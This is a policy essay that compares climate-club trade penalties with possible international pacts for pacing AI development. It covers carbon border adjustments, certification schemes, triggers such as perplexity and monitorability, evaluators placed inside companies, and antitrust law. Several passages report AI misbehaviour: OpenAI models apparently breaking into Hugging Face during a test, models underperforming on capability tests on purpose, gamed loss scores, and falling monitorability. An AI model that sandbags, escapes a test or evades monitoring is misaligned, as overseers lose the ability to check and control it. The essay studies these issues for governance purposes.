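The club fails at $100 because membership costs much more than at $25, while the tariff hurts an outsider no more than before. Raising the carbon price from $25 to $100 quadruples both the size of the emission cuts and the cost of cutting the last tonne, so the total cost rises about sixteenfold. At medium tariffs, so many countries preferred to pay the tariff that a club aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than one aiming for $50.

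Members of an AI agreement would face the same limit. A trade penalty large enough to make a developer or country accept safety tests may be far too small to make it accept a year's delay.

Nordhaus's model favors the club by assuming that a treaty would forbid outsiders to retaliate, which would require changes to international trade law. But it also predicts less cooperation than the Kyoto Protocol achieved. When Nordhaus started the model with the protocol's original members and no tariff, every run ended with no club. In reality, 36 countries stayed and complied, although the protocol required little of them.

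The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, objects that a uniform tariff treats clean and dirty imports alike and could damage the members' own economies. The first objection matters less if the tariff gets countries to join, because members must price all their carbon. The second is more serious because a member gains from its tariff only if foreign sellers absorb enough of it, and a small country has little power to make them do so.

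A single-period model also can't show whether a club would survive as the carbon price rises over the decades. Nordhaus studied this in a working paper, *Climate Club Futures*, and then in *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021), which follows a club through many periods. He found that tariffs combined with rapid progress in low-carbon technology can achieve governments' climate goals. In a talk published in *Steps Toward International Climate Governance* (Nordhaus, Goldberg and Barrett, 2021), he estimated that tariffs could support a carbon price of $100 to $200 a tonne, depending on the tariff. He thought this would probably not be enough without better technology.

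Better technology makes membership cheaper, so the same tariff can hold members to deeper emissions cuts. Faster or cheaper safety methods would do the same for an AI club. If thorough testing of a model took a week instead of three months, a modest penalty might be enough to make a developer do it.

### How many members a penalty needs

In the five-player example, a player gains 0.6 by not contributing while the other four do, so a penalty above 0.6 sustains full cooperation. If the penalty is 0.7, a player who doesn't contribute ends with 0.9 instead of 1.0.

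But the members usually impose the penalty, so its size depends on how many members there are. Suppose each member takes 0.25 from each outsider and loses nothing by doing so. The last column adds retaliation, with each outsider taking 0.25 from each member.

| Members already in | Next player gets by staying out | By joining | By joining, if outsiders retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
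| 1 | 0.15 | −0.2 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without retaliation, the fourth and fifth players join once three are in. If outsiders retaliate, four must be in before the last one joins. Three members facing retaliation from two outsiders would get −0.3 each and would do better to disband. If all five join, nobody is penalized and each gets 1.0, the same as if no penalty had been threatened.

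Scott Barrett calls this pattern "tipping". In experiments he summarised in *Steps Toward International Climate Governance*, he and Astrid Dannenberg found that linking trade to a public good can work if the gain from free-riding is small compared with the gain from avoiding a trade war. That condition holds in the table when there are four members, because their penalties add up to 1.0 and free-riding saves only 0.6. If contributing took 1.5 instead of 1, free-riding would save 1.1, and the four members' penalties would be too small to bring in the fifth.

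Barrett concluded that governments should not start imposing tariffs one by one, because the first two or three may never attract enough others to join them. He prefers a treaty that takes effect only above a critical level of participation. Bertram (2016), in *William Nordhaus's Climate Club Proposal*, reads Nordhaus's plan as a threshold commitment of this kind, under which the first members would not have to fight a trade war alone.

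### Charging for the carbon in a product

A border adjustment is milder than Nordhaus's penalty, though people often confuse the two. It charges imports for the carbon emitted in making them, so that a foreign steelmaker doesn't undercut a domestic one merely because its government lets it pollute for free. This protects members from unfair competition but does much less to make outsiders join.

Suppose an outsider in the five-player example exports a fifth of its output to the members. An adjustment charges it a fifth of the 1 it saved by not contributing, or 0.2. Without the charge, contributing would leave it 0.6 worse off than staying out, so it pays the 0.2 and stays out. It would have to export more than 60 per cent of its output to the members before the charge made contributing worthwhile. Nordhaus gives American coal power as a real example. The United States exports less than 1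 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a foreign charge on that electricity would hardly affect it.

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, hydrogen, fertilisers and electricity. It entered its definitive phase on 1 January 2026. Since 1 April, according to CMS's *EU CBAM*, only authorised importers have been able to bring these goods into the EU. They must report the carbon their suppliers emitted in making the goods and, from 2027, buy certificates to cover those emissions.

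The price of a CBAM certificate follows what European producers pay for emission allowances. The European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026) announced the first quarterly price on 7 April, which S&P Global reported as €75.36 a tonne. Importers must declare their 2026 emissions and hand over the certificates by 30 September 2027. According to Mondaq, the penalty for failing to hand over certificates is €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation.

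An importer can deduct any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home. Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the first certificate price, the full charge would be about €151. If the producer had already paid its own government €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the charge would fall to about €111. (At first importers pay much less than this, because European producers still receive many allowances free and importers get a matching reduction. The EU plans to phase out both by 2034.)

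The deduction gives a foreign government a reason to price carbon, since its exporters will pay either way and a domestic carbon price lets it collect the money. Some governments may be responding. Turkey, which sells around two fifths of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market. China extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. But China had long planned this expansion, and governments have other reasons to price carbon, so the timing is only suggestive. The full charge is also still years away.

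Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared the two approaches in a model of world trade. They worked out the best possible border taxes and found that these would reduce world emissions by only 1.3 per cent, which is 3.4 per cent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price could achieve. A club that used tariffs as a threat did far better:

| Founding members | Carbon price that every country would accept | Share of the ideal reduction |
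|---|---|---|
| EU | – | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | About 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 68% |

Border taxes do little in the model because much of the world's carbon is emitted in making things that countries don't trade. The taxes also lower demand for fossil fuel, which makes the fuel cheaper for countries that don't tax it. Finally, the model taxes each foreign industry on its national average emissions, so a single firm gains nothing by becoming cleaner. This applies less to the EU's scheme, which lets importers report actual emissions. The model also leaves little room for foreign governments to respond by adopting a carbon price, though Europe may be starting to see this happen.

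A border adjustment can't be stricter than the rule at home. In early 2026 several EU governments called for weaker carbon rules to help their industries, and the price of European carbon allowances fell by almost €30, as S&P Global reported. The EU's carbon charge on imported steel will fall with the allowance price.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol went further than a tariff. From 1990 its members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Within a few years they also banned exports of the chemicals to those countries and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that obeyed the treaty's limits without joining could escape the bans, so the penalty depended on conduct rather than membership.

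Every country eventually joined. The ban was one reason, because a country outside the treaty risked losing both its supply of the chemicals and its customers for the goods. But companies also developed affordable substitutes, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Nobody can tell from this one treaty how many countries would have joined without the ban.

The treaty also told its members to consider banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 the members decided that such a ban was not feasible, because customs officers can't tell how a circuit board was cleaned.

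In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in cooling. Barrett expected this to work better than Kyoto's attempt to limit the same gases, because the Montreal Protocol has a trade measure. More than 160 countries have ratified the amendment, although its ban on trade with outsiders does not begin until 2033. A penalty that is certain but years away may be enough when countries are required to make only modest changes.

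### When outsiders strike back

Outsiders can also threaten the countries that impose penalties. The EU passed a law making all airlines, including foreign ones, pay for emissions on flights to and from Europe. The United States, China, India and others threatened to retaliate, and the EU suspended the measure for those flights. In Barrett's terms, the EU had acted without the critical mass it needed.

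A proposed emissions charge on shipping had more support but was still delayed. In April 2025 a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping body, approved rules that would charge large ships, including American ones, $100 to $380 a tonne for emissions above set limits. Before the final vote that October, the US government threatened supporters of the deal with visa restrictions, extra port fees and sanctions on officials. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

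The threats were probably not the only cause, since Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed the deal for their own reasons. But the United States acted at an effective moment. Nordhaus imagines outsiders deciding whether to join a club that already exists, whereas the US government threatened to penalise countries for trying to create one. A small state that voted for the deal would have received a tiny share of the climate benefit from its vote but borne the full American penalty.

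Retaliation doesn't always defeat a club. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, outsiders can respond with tariffs of their own, but every country eventually joins if the club doesn't ask too much. Outsiders in the model can't use visa restrictions or sanctions, however, and they can't act before the club does.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most developed plan for using market access in AI is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that met them. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. The country might, for example, have to license developers, large data centres and any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The scheme would not cover military AI.

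Members would bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold chips from those countries. A careful company in a lax country would lose its foreign customers, just as careless companies there would. This would be unfair to the careful company, but would give it a strong reason to lobby its government for better rules.

Trager and colleagues also address a problem that weakens most sanctions, which is that punishing an outsider is itself a public good, because each member would rather let the others lose the trade. Under their plan, a country could keep its certificate only if its own laws contained the import ban. Members would therefore enforce the ban by default, and a government that wanted to avoid doing so would have to persuade the others to change the rules. The plan's weakness is that if one major market left, others could follow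 one after another.

Aviation already ties market access to safety standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign regulators meet international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add routes to the United States. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but that the task force's effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. A certificate for AI could have the same flaw, with countries passing the right laws while developers carried on as before.

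Countries also regulate AI in ways that are hard to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on almost everything else. Most that define general-purpose AI use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger. An international body could judge the results of each country's rules instead of their wording, as the Financial Action Task Force tries to do, but that leaves more room for argument over which countries pass.

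Members might not go through with the ban. Nordhaus's tariff raises money for the countries that impose it, while a ban on a leading AI model raises none and takes a useful tool away from the members' own companies. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major players could start the scheme. That would work much better if the United States were one of them, because a ban on American models would cut members off from most of the best AI in the world.

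### The EU's power over its own market

The EU can restrict market access without a treaty. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act is a product rule rather than a club, so an American developer can comply with it whatever the US government does. The EU can therefore improve the conduct of foreign companies without waiting for their governments, but the Act gives those governments no particular reason to regulate. A developer could also follow the rules for the model it sells in Europe and take more risks with the models it sells elsewhere.

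The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, when some of the greatest dangers arise. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while serving customers, so a power that applies only once a model is on sale may come too late for an accident of that kind. A company that kept its most capable model for its own researchers would also have no European sales of that model to lose.

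Companies can also keep their products out of a market instead of meeting its conditions. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. European businesses lost access to the models, but this did not make the models safer for anyone else.

### What a border charge on AI would measure

A customs officer can charge for carbon by the tonne because every tonne is equivalent, but missing safety work has no such unit. The nearest equivalent is the money a developer saved by skipping precautions that members require.

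Suppose a foreign developer saves €100 million by not testing its model. It sells €5 billion of AI services worldwide, including €1 billion in the EU. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the developer can't pass the tariff on to its customers.

| Measure | Loss to the developer |
|---|---|
| Border adjustment on the EU's share of the saving | €20 million |
| 10% tariff on its EU sales | €100 million |
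| Largest fine under the AI Act | €150 million |
| Loss of the EU market | €1 billion in sales |

The border adjustment leaves the developer €80 million better off for having skipped the tests. The tariff just cancels the saving. The fine would deter the developer only if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than two thirds. Losing access to the EU market would deter it in this case, but not if the EU were demanding a delay that would cost it several billion euros worldwide.

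Even the adjustment's €20 million depends on a number that nobody outside the company knows. Regulators could charge for something easier to count, such as the computing power used in training, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. The charge would also rise with sales even though the danger doesn't. A second tonne of carbon does about as much harm as the first, but a model that helps one customer build a weapon may do most of its harm through that customer.

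A tariff on AI services would also be hard to collect. When a French company uses an American model over the internet, nothing passes through customs, and the computer running the model may be in Ireland. The EU could require foreign providers to register and pay on their European sales, as it already does for value-added tax. But World Trade Organization (WTO) members promised in 1998 not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they repeatedly renewed that promise over the next quarter century.

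Banning an AI service is simpler than imposing a charge on it. A government can forbid businesses to buy the service and banks to process the payments. Trager and colleagues' broader ban, on goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain, would be much harder to apply. Engineers may have used AI to design a car, write its software and plan its delivery without leaving any trace in the car. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a simpler version of this problem and limited their ban to products that contained the controlled substances. An AI club would probably have to limit its ban in the same way, to AI services and products that contain a model.

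### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. Because the download is free, a percentage tariff on it would be zero. Once people have copies, the developer can't withdraw the model, and an order to stop offering it in Europe doesn't remove it from European computers. Meta withheld its Llama models from the EU through the licence, which is a legal barrier rather than a physical one.

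A club would do better to regulate the businesses that make money from such a model. It could ban cloud companies from hosting an uncertified model and large firms from building it into their products. Most companies would obey, since they have offices and bank accounts that a regulator can reach. The developer would then lose some of the influence and customers it had hoped to gain by giving the model away. Criminals and anyone outside the club would ignore the ban, so it could discourage careless releases but would do little about a model that had already been released.

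The club would also have to decide what counts as the same model. A European company could retrain a downloaded model on its own data and sell the result under a new name. The ban would be easy to evade if it didn't cover retrained models, but covering them could make a small company lose its product because a developer abroad had failed to do the required testing years before.

### Trade law and retaliation

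Trager and colleagues argue that WTO rules would probably allow the import ban they propose. The rules make exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security, as long as the measures are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A WTO panel would weigh how important the ban's aim was, how much the ban contributed to that aim, how severely it restricted trade, and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

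A club's trade penalties could fail that last test, because its members could certify individual developers instead of their governments. The United States lost a case on similar grounds in 1998. It had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, even when the boats that caught the shrimp used the right nets. WTO judges accepted the aim but objected to the way the United States applied the ban. The United States won a later ruling after it made its standards more flexible and negotiated with the countries concerned. To avoid the same problem, an AI club could accept different national laws that achieve the same result and let a careful company in an uncertified country qualify on its own.

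*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes another way to fit WTO rules. It combines high tariffs on carbon-intensive goods from outsiders with conservation measures in the same industries at home, plus a uniform surcharge of at most 10 per cent. Matching a trade restriction with one at home makes it look less like protectionism. For an AI club, that would mean applying the same tests to its own developers as to foreign ones. Nordhaus thought it unwise to fit his tariff into the existing rules and wanted governments to amend them openly.

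WTO law is a weaker obstacle to such penalties than it used to be. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. Pinelopi Goldberg, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the WTO "nearly defunct" in her reply to Nordhaus. But an outsider that retaliates against the club's ban can often block a ruling in the same way.

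The United States has applied trade pressure in technology disputes without waiting for a legal ruling. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. A country that barred American models for lack of a safety certificate could expect at least as strong a response, and it would need those chips to build its own models.

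Europe is in a better position than Canada because its market is larger and American developers want its customers. Even so, Europe would be safer asking for something those developers can easily provide, such as outside testing, than demanding a slowdown that the US government opposes. A company might agree to testing before its government had decided whether to retaliate.

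## Checking whether others have kept their side

A company can agree to testing quickly, unlike a slowdown, but somebody still has to check whether it ran the tests. Tariffs on careless countries, chip supplies reserved for careful ones, and offers to match a rival's delay also require checking. Each needs a trigger, an observable fact that brings a duty into force or releases the parties from it.

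### Choosing a trigger

A good trigger rises and falls with the danger, is hard for a party to manipulate, and is visible to others before the harm is done. Checking it doesn't reveal a company's methods to its rivals or a state's secrets to its adversaries. No candidate meets all of these requirements.

| Trigger | When it is known | Easiest way round it | What a checker must see |
|---|---|---|---|
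| Training compute | Before the run starts | Split one run into several | Chip counts and usage records |
| Capability tests | After training | Make the model do badly on purpose | The finished model |
| Safety procedures | Throughout | Follow the form and ignore the results | Internal records and staff |
| Perplexity | During training | Spoil the model's predictions of the test text | The partly trained model |

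Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to observe in time, but it becomes a less reliable measure of danger as the years pass. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a run just below a fixed limit would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start.

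Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent, and the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. A treaty that named a particular test would need a way to replace it every year or two.

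Developers fully control their safety procedures, so these are a fair thing to promise. But the parties would first have to agree on which procedures count. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was only beginning to work with companies on that. AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several existing practices, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during model development.

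### How perplexity works

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another trigger, based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, which developers first train it to do in a stage called pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and its perplexity depends on the probability it assigned to the actual next token.

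Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.1. The perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.1, or about 2.15, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 0.77 here.

Small differences in loss matter a great deal. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. That is a drop in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

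Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. If so, perplexity tracks the source of new abilities, whatever form they take. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

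Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. The disclosure let outsiders see for the first time that pretraining loss had begun to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the published models and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

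### The dispute over perplexity

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss "an excellent research tool" and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The most damaging problem with loss is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining, especially in reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

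| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and the others would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can worsen its score with little effort and without weakening the model. In the three-token example, a model that gave the last token a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.8 would have a loss of 1.23 and look worse than GPT-3.5. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that, but they might not be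 able to tell whether an odd choice of training data was a trick or a legitimate experiment.

Even honest scores are hard to compare. If another model split the same text into two longer tokens and predicted it equally well overall, its loss would be 1.15 instead of 0.77. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but each company also uses its own private code for the measurement. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text. The third party would have to keep the text from the developers, since a model trained on it would score too well.

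Such errors matter less than they used to, because a discrepancy of 0.01 corresponds to about three weeks of progress at the 2026 pace, compared with more than five months at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. How much a cap would slow progress is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall. If leading companies followed the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure they would, since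 a company that could no longer improve pretraining would put all its effort into the alternatives.

Halving the pace would still be a large achievement for a voluntary limit. The two companies also disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had conceded that perplexity leaves out later training and is hard to compare between companies, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan wants to add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up research. These additions would make the limit harder to get round, but they are harder to measure than loss.

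Larsen and colleagues support the cap as one part of a wider scheme but raise a problem that neither company has solved. While the cap holds, researchers keep finding better training methods that they are not allowed to use on a larger scale. A company that broke the cap could then leap ahead, as could anyone who had stolen the methods, so the temptation to break it grows the longer it lasts.

### Whether people can still monitor the models

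OpenAI wants the first shared limit to depend on how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this monitorability. In practice, a second AI model often reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, and blocks anything harmful.

This condition tracks the danger more closely than perplexity does, because a capable model does less harm if somebody can catch it in time. But it is getting harder to meet. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) uses AISI's pre-release model tests to track the properties that make monitoring possible. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May.

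A limit that lifts only when monitoring is good enough could last much longer than the companies expect when they sign. Safety may require that, but the longer the limit lasts, the more reason each company has to interpret "good enough" loosely. The companies would need to agree at the start on the test for monitoring and on who decides whether it has been met, before anyone knows which of them will want to go faster.

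### Evaluators inside the company

A trusted outsider can check a company without publishing its secrets by inspecting them and reporting only a verdict. Amodei's September plan would place evaluators inside companies, which he calls the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models.

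Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began on 15 October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

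That reservation mattered in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have to accept METR's reading of evidence it could not see.

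The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also suspects an attempt to evade oversight. The November report counts against that suspicion, since METR disclosed how much Anthropic had removed. But the point about authority stands, because an evaluator is of little use if a company that decides to cheat can dismiss it.

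Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have that authority. American examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's books and can order it to change its practices. But supervisors don't always use these powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not pressed the bank hard enough.

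A pact between companies also needs evaluators who apply the same standard. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture, the health-security group SecureBio and METR, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research, another evaluator, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. If METR passed Anthropic and Apollo failed OpenAI, OpenAI could blame the evaluator. A single team with access to both companies would avoid that argument, and it could compare their scores without sharing them with the other company.

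### Data centres and chips

Governments are unlikely to let a foreign team read their companies' files, so proposals for checking on states concentrate on hardware. A hundred thousand advanced chips draw more than 100 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment they need. Records of chip sales also help, because few companies make the chips. These methods can reveal that a large data centre exists, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

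In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether AI developers are keeping their commitments on training. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the record matched the saved copies. A developer that hid a run would have chips whose time it couldn't account for. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were, because they couldn't check chips that nobody had declared.

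Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten verification methods in 2024 and sorted them by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. Satellite images and intelligence need none, inspections need its permission, and devices built into chips need rules for the hardware. A year later Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent approaches. Some use security features in chips or monitors attached to them, and others rely on people such as whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually use these approaches to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI work, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

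A treaty could soon rely on counts of chips and large sites, but not yet on proof of what the chips were computing. This favours simple rules, because it would be far easier for inspectors to confirm that a declared data centre was switched off than that it was running only permitted work. But a shutdown is also the hardest rule to get anyone to accept.

### The comparison with emissions reporting

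Climate treaties rely mainly on self-reporting. Governments calculate most of their carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the fuel they burn by standard factors, and teams of foreign experts review the results. This works fairly well because fuel use also appears in other records, such as sales, imports and taxes. But it is far from exact. In 2015 China revised its energy statistics and disclosed that it had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than it had reported.

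Atmospheric measurements can also reveal violations of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical the protocol had banned, had been rising since about 2012. No government had reported the increase, and later measurements traced much of it to eastern China. Other countries could not detect a secret AI training run by sampling their own air.

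Emissions reports are also slow. An industrialised country's figures arrive about fifteen months after the year they describe, but the delay does little harm because climate damage builds up over decades. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked cases, pacing broke down if progress stayed hidden for more than eleven months. An AI pact with the same reporting delay as emissions would fail in that case even if every report were honest.

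### When one alarm ends the pact

Any method of checking will sometimes accuse an honest party or miss a cheat. Suppose inspectors check every player in the five-player example each quarter, and a single report of a breach permanently releases everyone from their commitments. Each player values a quarter's payoff at 0.95 times that of the quarter before. The last column gives the chance of detection per quarter that would deter a player from cheating.

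| False alarms, per player per quarter | Chance an honest pact lasts three years | Value of the pact to an honest player | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 | 3% |
| 1% | 55% | 10.4 | 7% |
| 5% | 5% | 3.8 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 2.3 | 52% |

A player that cheats gains 0.6 a quarter and risks losing the rest of the pact. If inspectors never raise a false alarm, the pact is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and nobody would risk that for 0.6 unless detection were very unlikely. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the pact has only a 77 per cent (0.95⁵) chance of surviving each quarter, and its value falls to 3.8. Even an honest player then expects the pact to collapse soon, so it has much less to lose by cheating.

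More sensitive monitoring can therefore make things worse. Inspectors who demand strong evidence might catch 20 per cent of cheats each quarter and wrongly accuse 1 per cent of honest players. Accepting weaker evidence might raise those rates to 50 per cent and 10 per cent. The first standard deters cheating by a wide margin. The second narrowly fails to deter it, and its false accusations would almost certainly end the pact within three years even if nobody cheated.

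A second check makes an honest pact much more likely to last. Suppose the first check catches half of all cheats and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest players. An accusation then leads to a closer inspection instead of releasing everyone from the pact. The inspection upholds 80 per cent of true accusations and 10 per cent of false ones, so the false-alarm rate drops to 0.5 per cent and the detection rate to 40 per cent. An honest pact's chance of lasting three years rises from 5 per cent to 74 per cent, and detection is still far above the 5 per cent or so needed for deterrence.

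Milder penalties require better detection to deter cheating. If a report suspended the pact for one quarter instead of ending it, false alarms would do little damage, but a player would cheat unless it faced at least a 63 per cent chance of detection, even with no false alarms. Penalties that grow with each confirmed breach are a reasonable compromise. The Kyoto Protocol took a similar approach to reporting. In April 2008 its enforcement branch barred Greece from emissions trading because of flaws in the country's system for compiling emissions figures, and readmitted it that November after it fixed them, without releasing any other country from its own target.

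The second check also takes time. At a detection rate of 40 per cent a quarter, cheating goes undetected for two and a half quarters on average, compared with two quarters at 50 per cent. That could be long enough to train a dangerous model. The pact could require the accused developer to delay its next large training run until the inspectors had finished, while the other four remained bound by their own promises.

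## Antitrust law and agreements between rival companies

A pact may be illegal if its members are companies, even if they can check each other's compliance. Suppose Anthropic offered to delay its next large training run by three months if OpenAI and Google DeepMind delayed theirs, and both accepted. All three would then release better models later than if they had competed, and their customers would have no faster company to turn to. Antitrust law, as competition law is called in the United States, forbids most agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. It doesn't stop governments from signing a treaty or passing a law with the same effect.

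### Why a slowdown pact resembles a cartel

Members of a cartel face the same dilemma as careful AI developers. Two oil producers would both earn more if both pumped less, but each does better by pumping more while the other holds back. Unless they can make a deal, both keep pumping and drivers get cheaper petrol. Antitrust law bans the deal because the public gains from the producers' dilemma. When AI developers race, the public gets better models sooner but also faces more danger. The promise "I will if you will" could solve either dilemma, so we can't tell from its wording whether the public would be better off.

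The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or *per se*, including agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A plaintiff has to prove only that the rivals agreed, and good intentions are no defence. The Justice Department can prosecute executives for such agreements, and they face up to ten years in prison.

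Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

A court might well find a bare promise to delay releases illegal in itself, because it limits output. The court would probably weigh the effects of a promise not to release models that fail a common safety test, since that looks more like a product standard.

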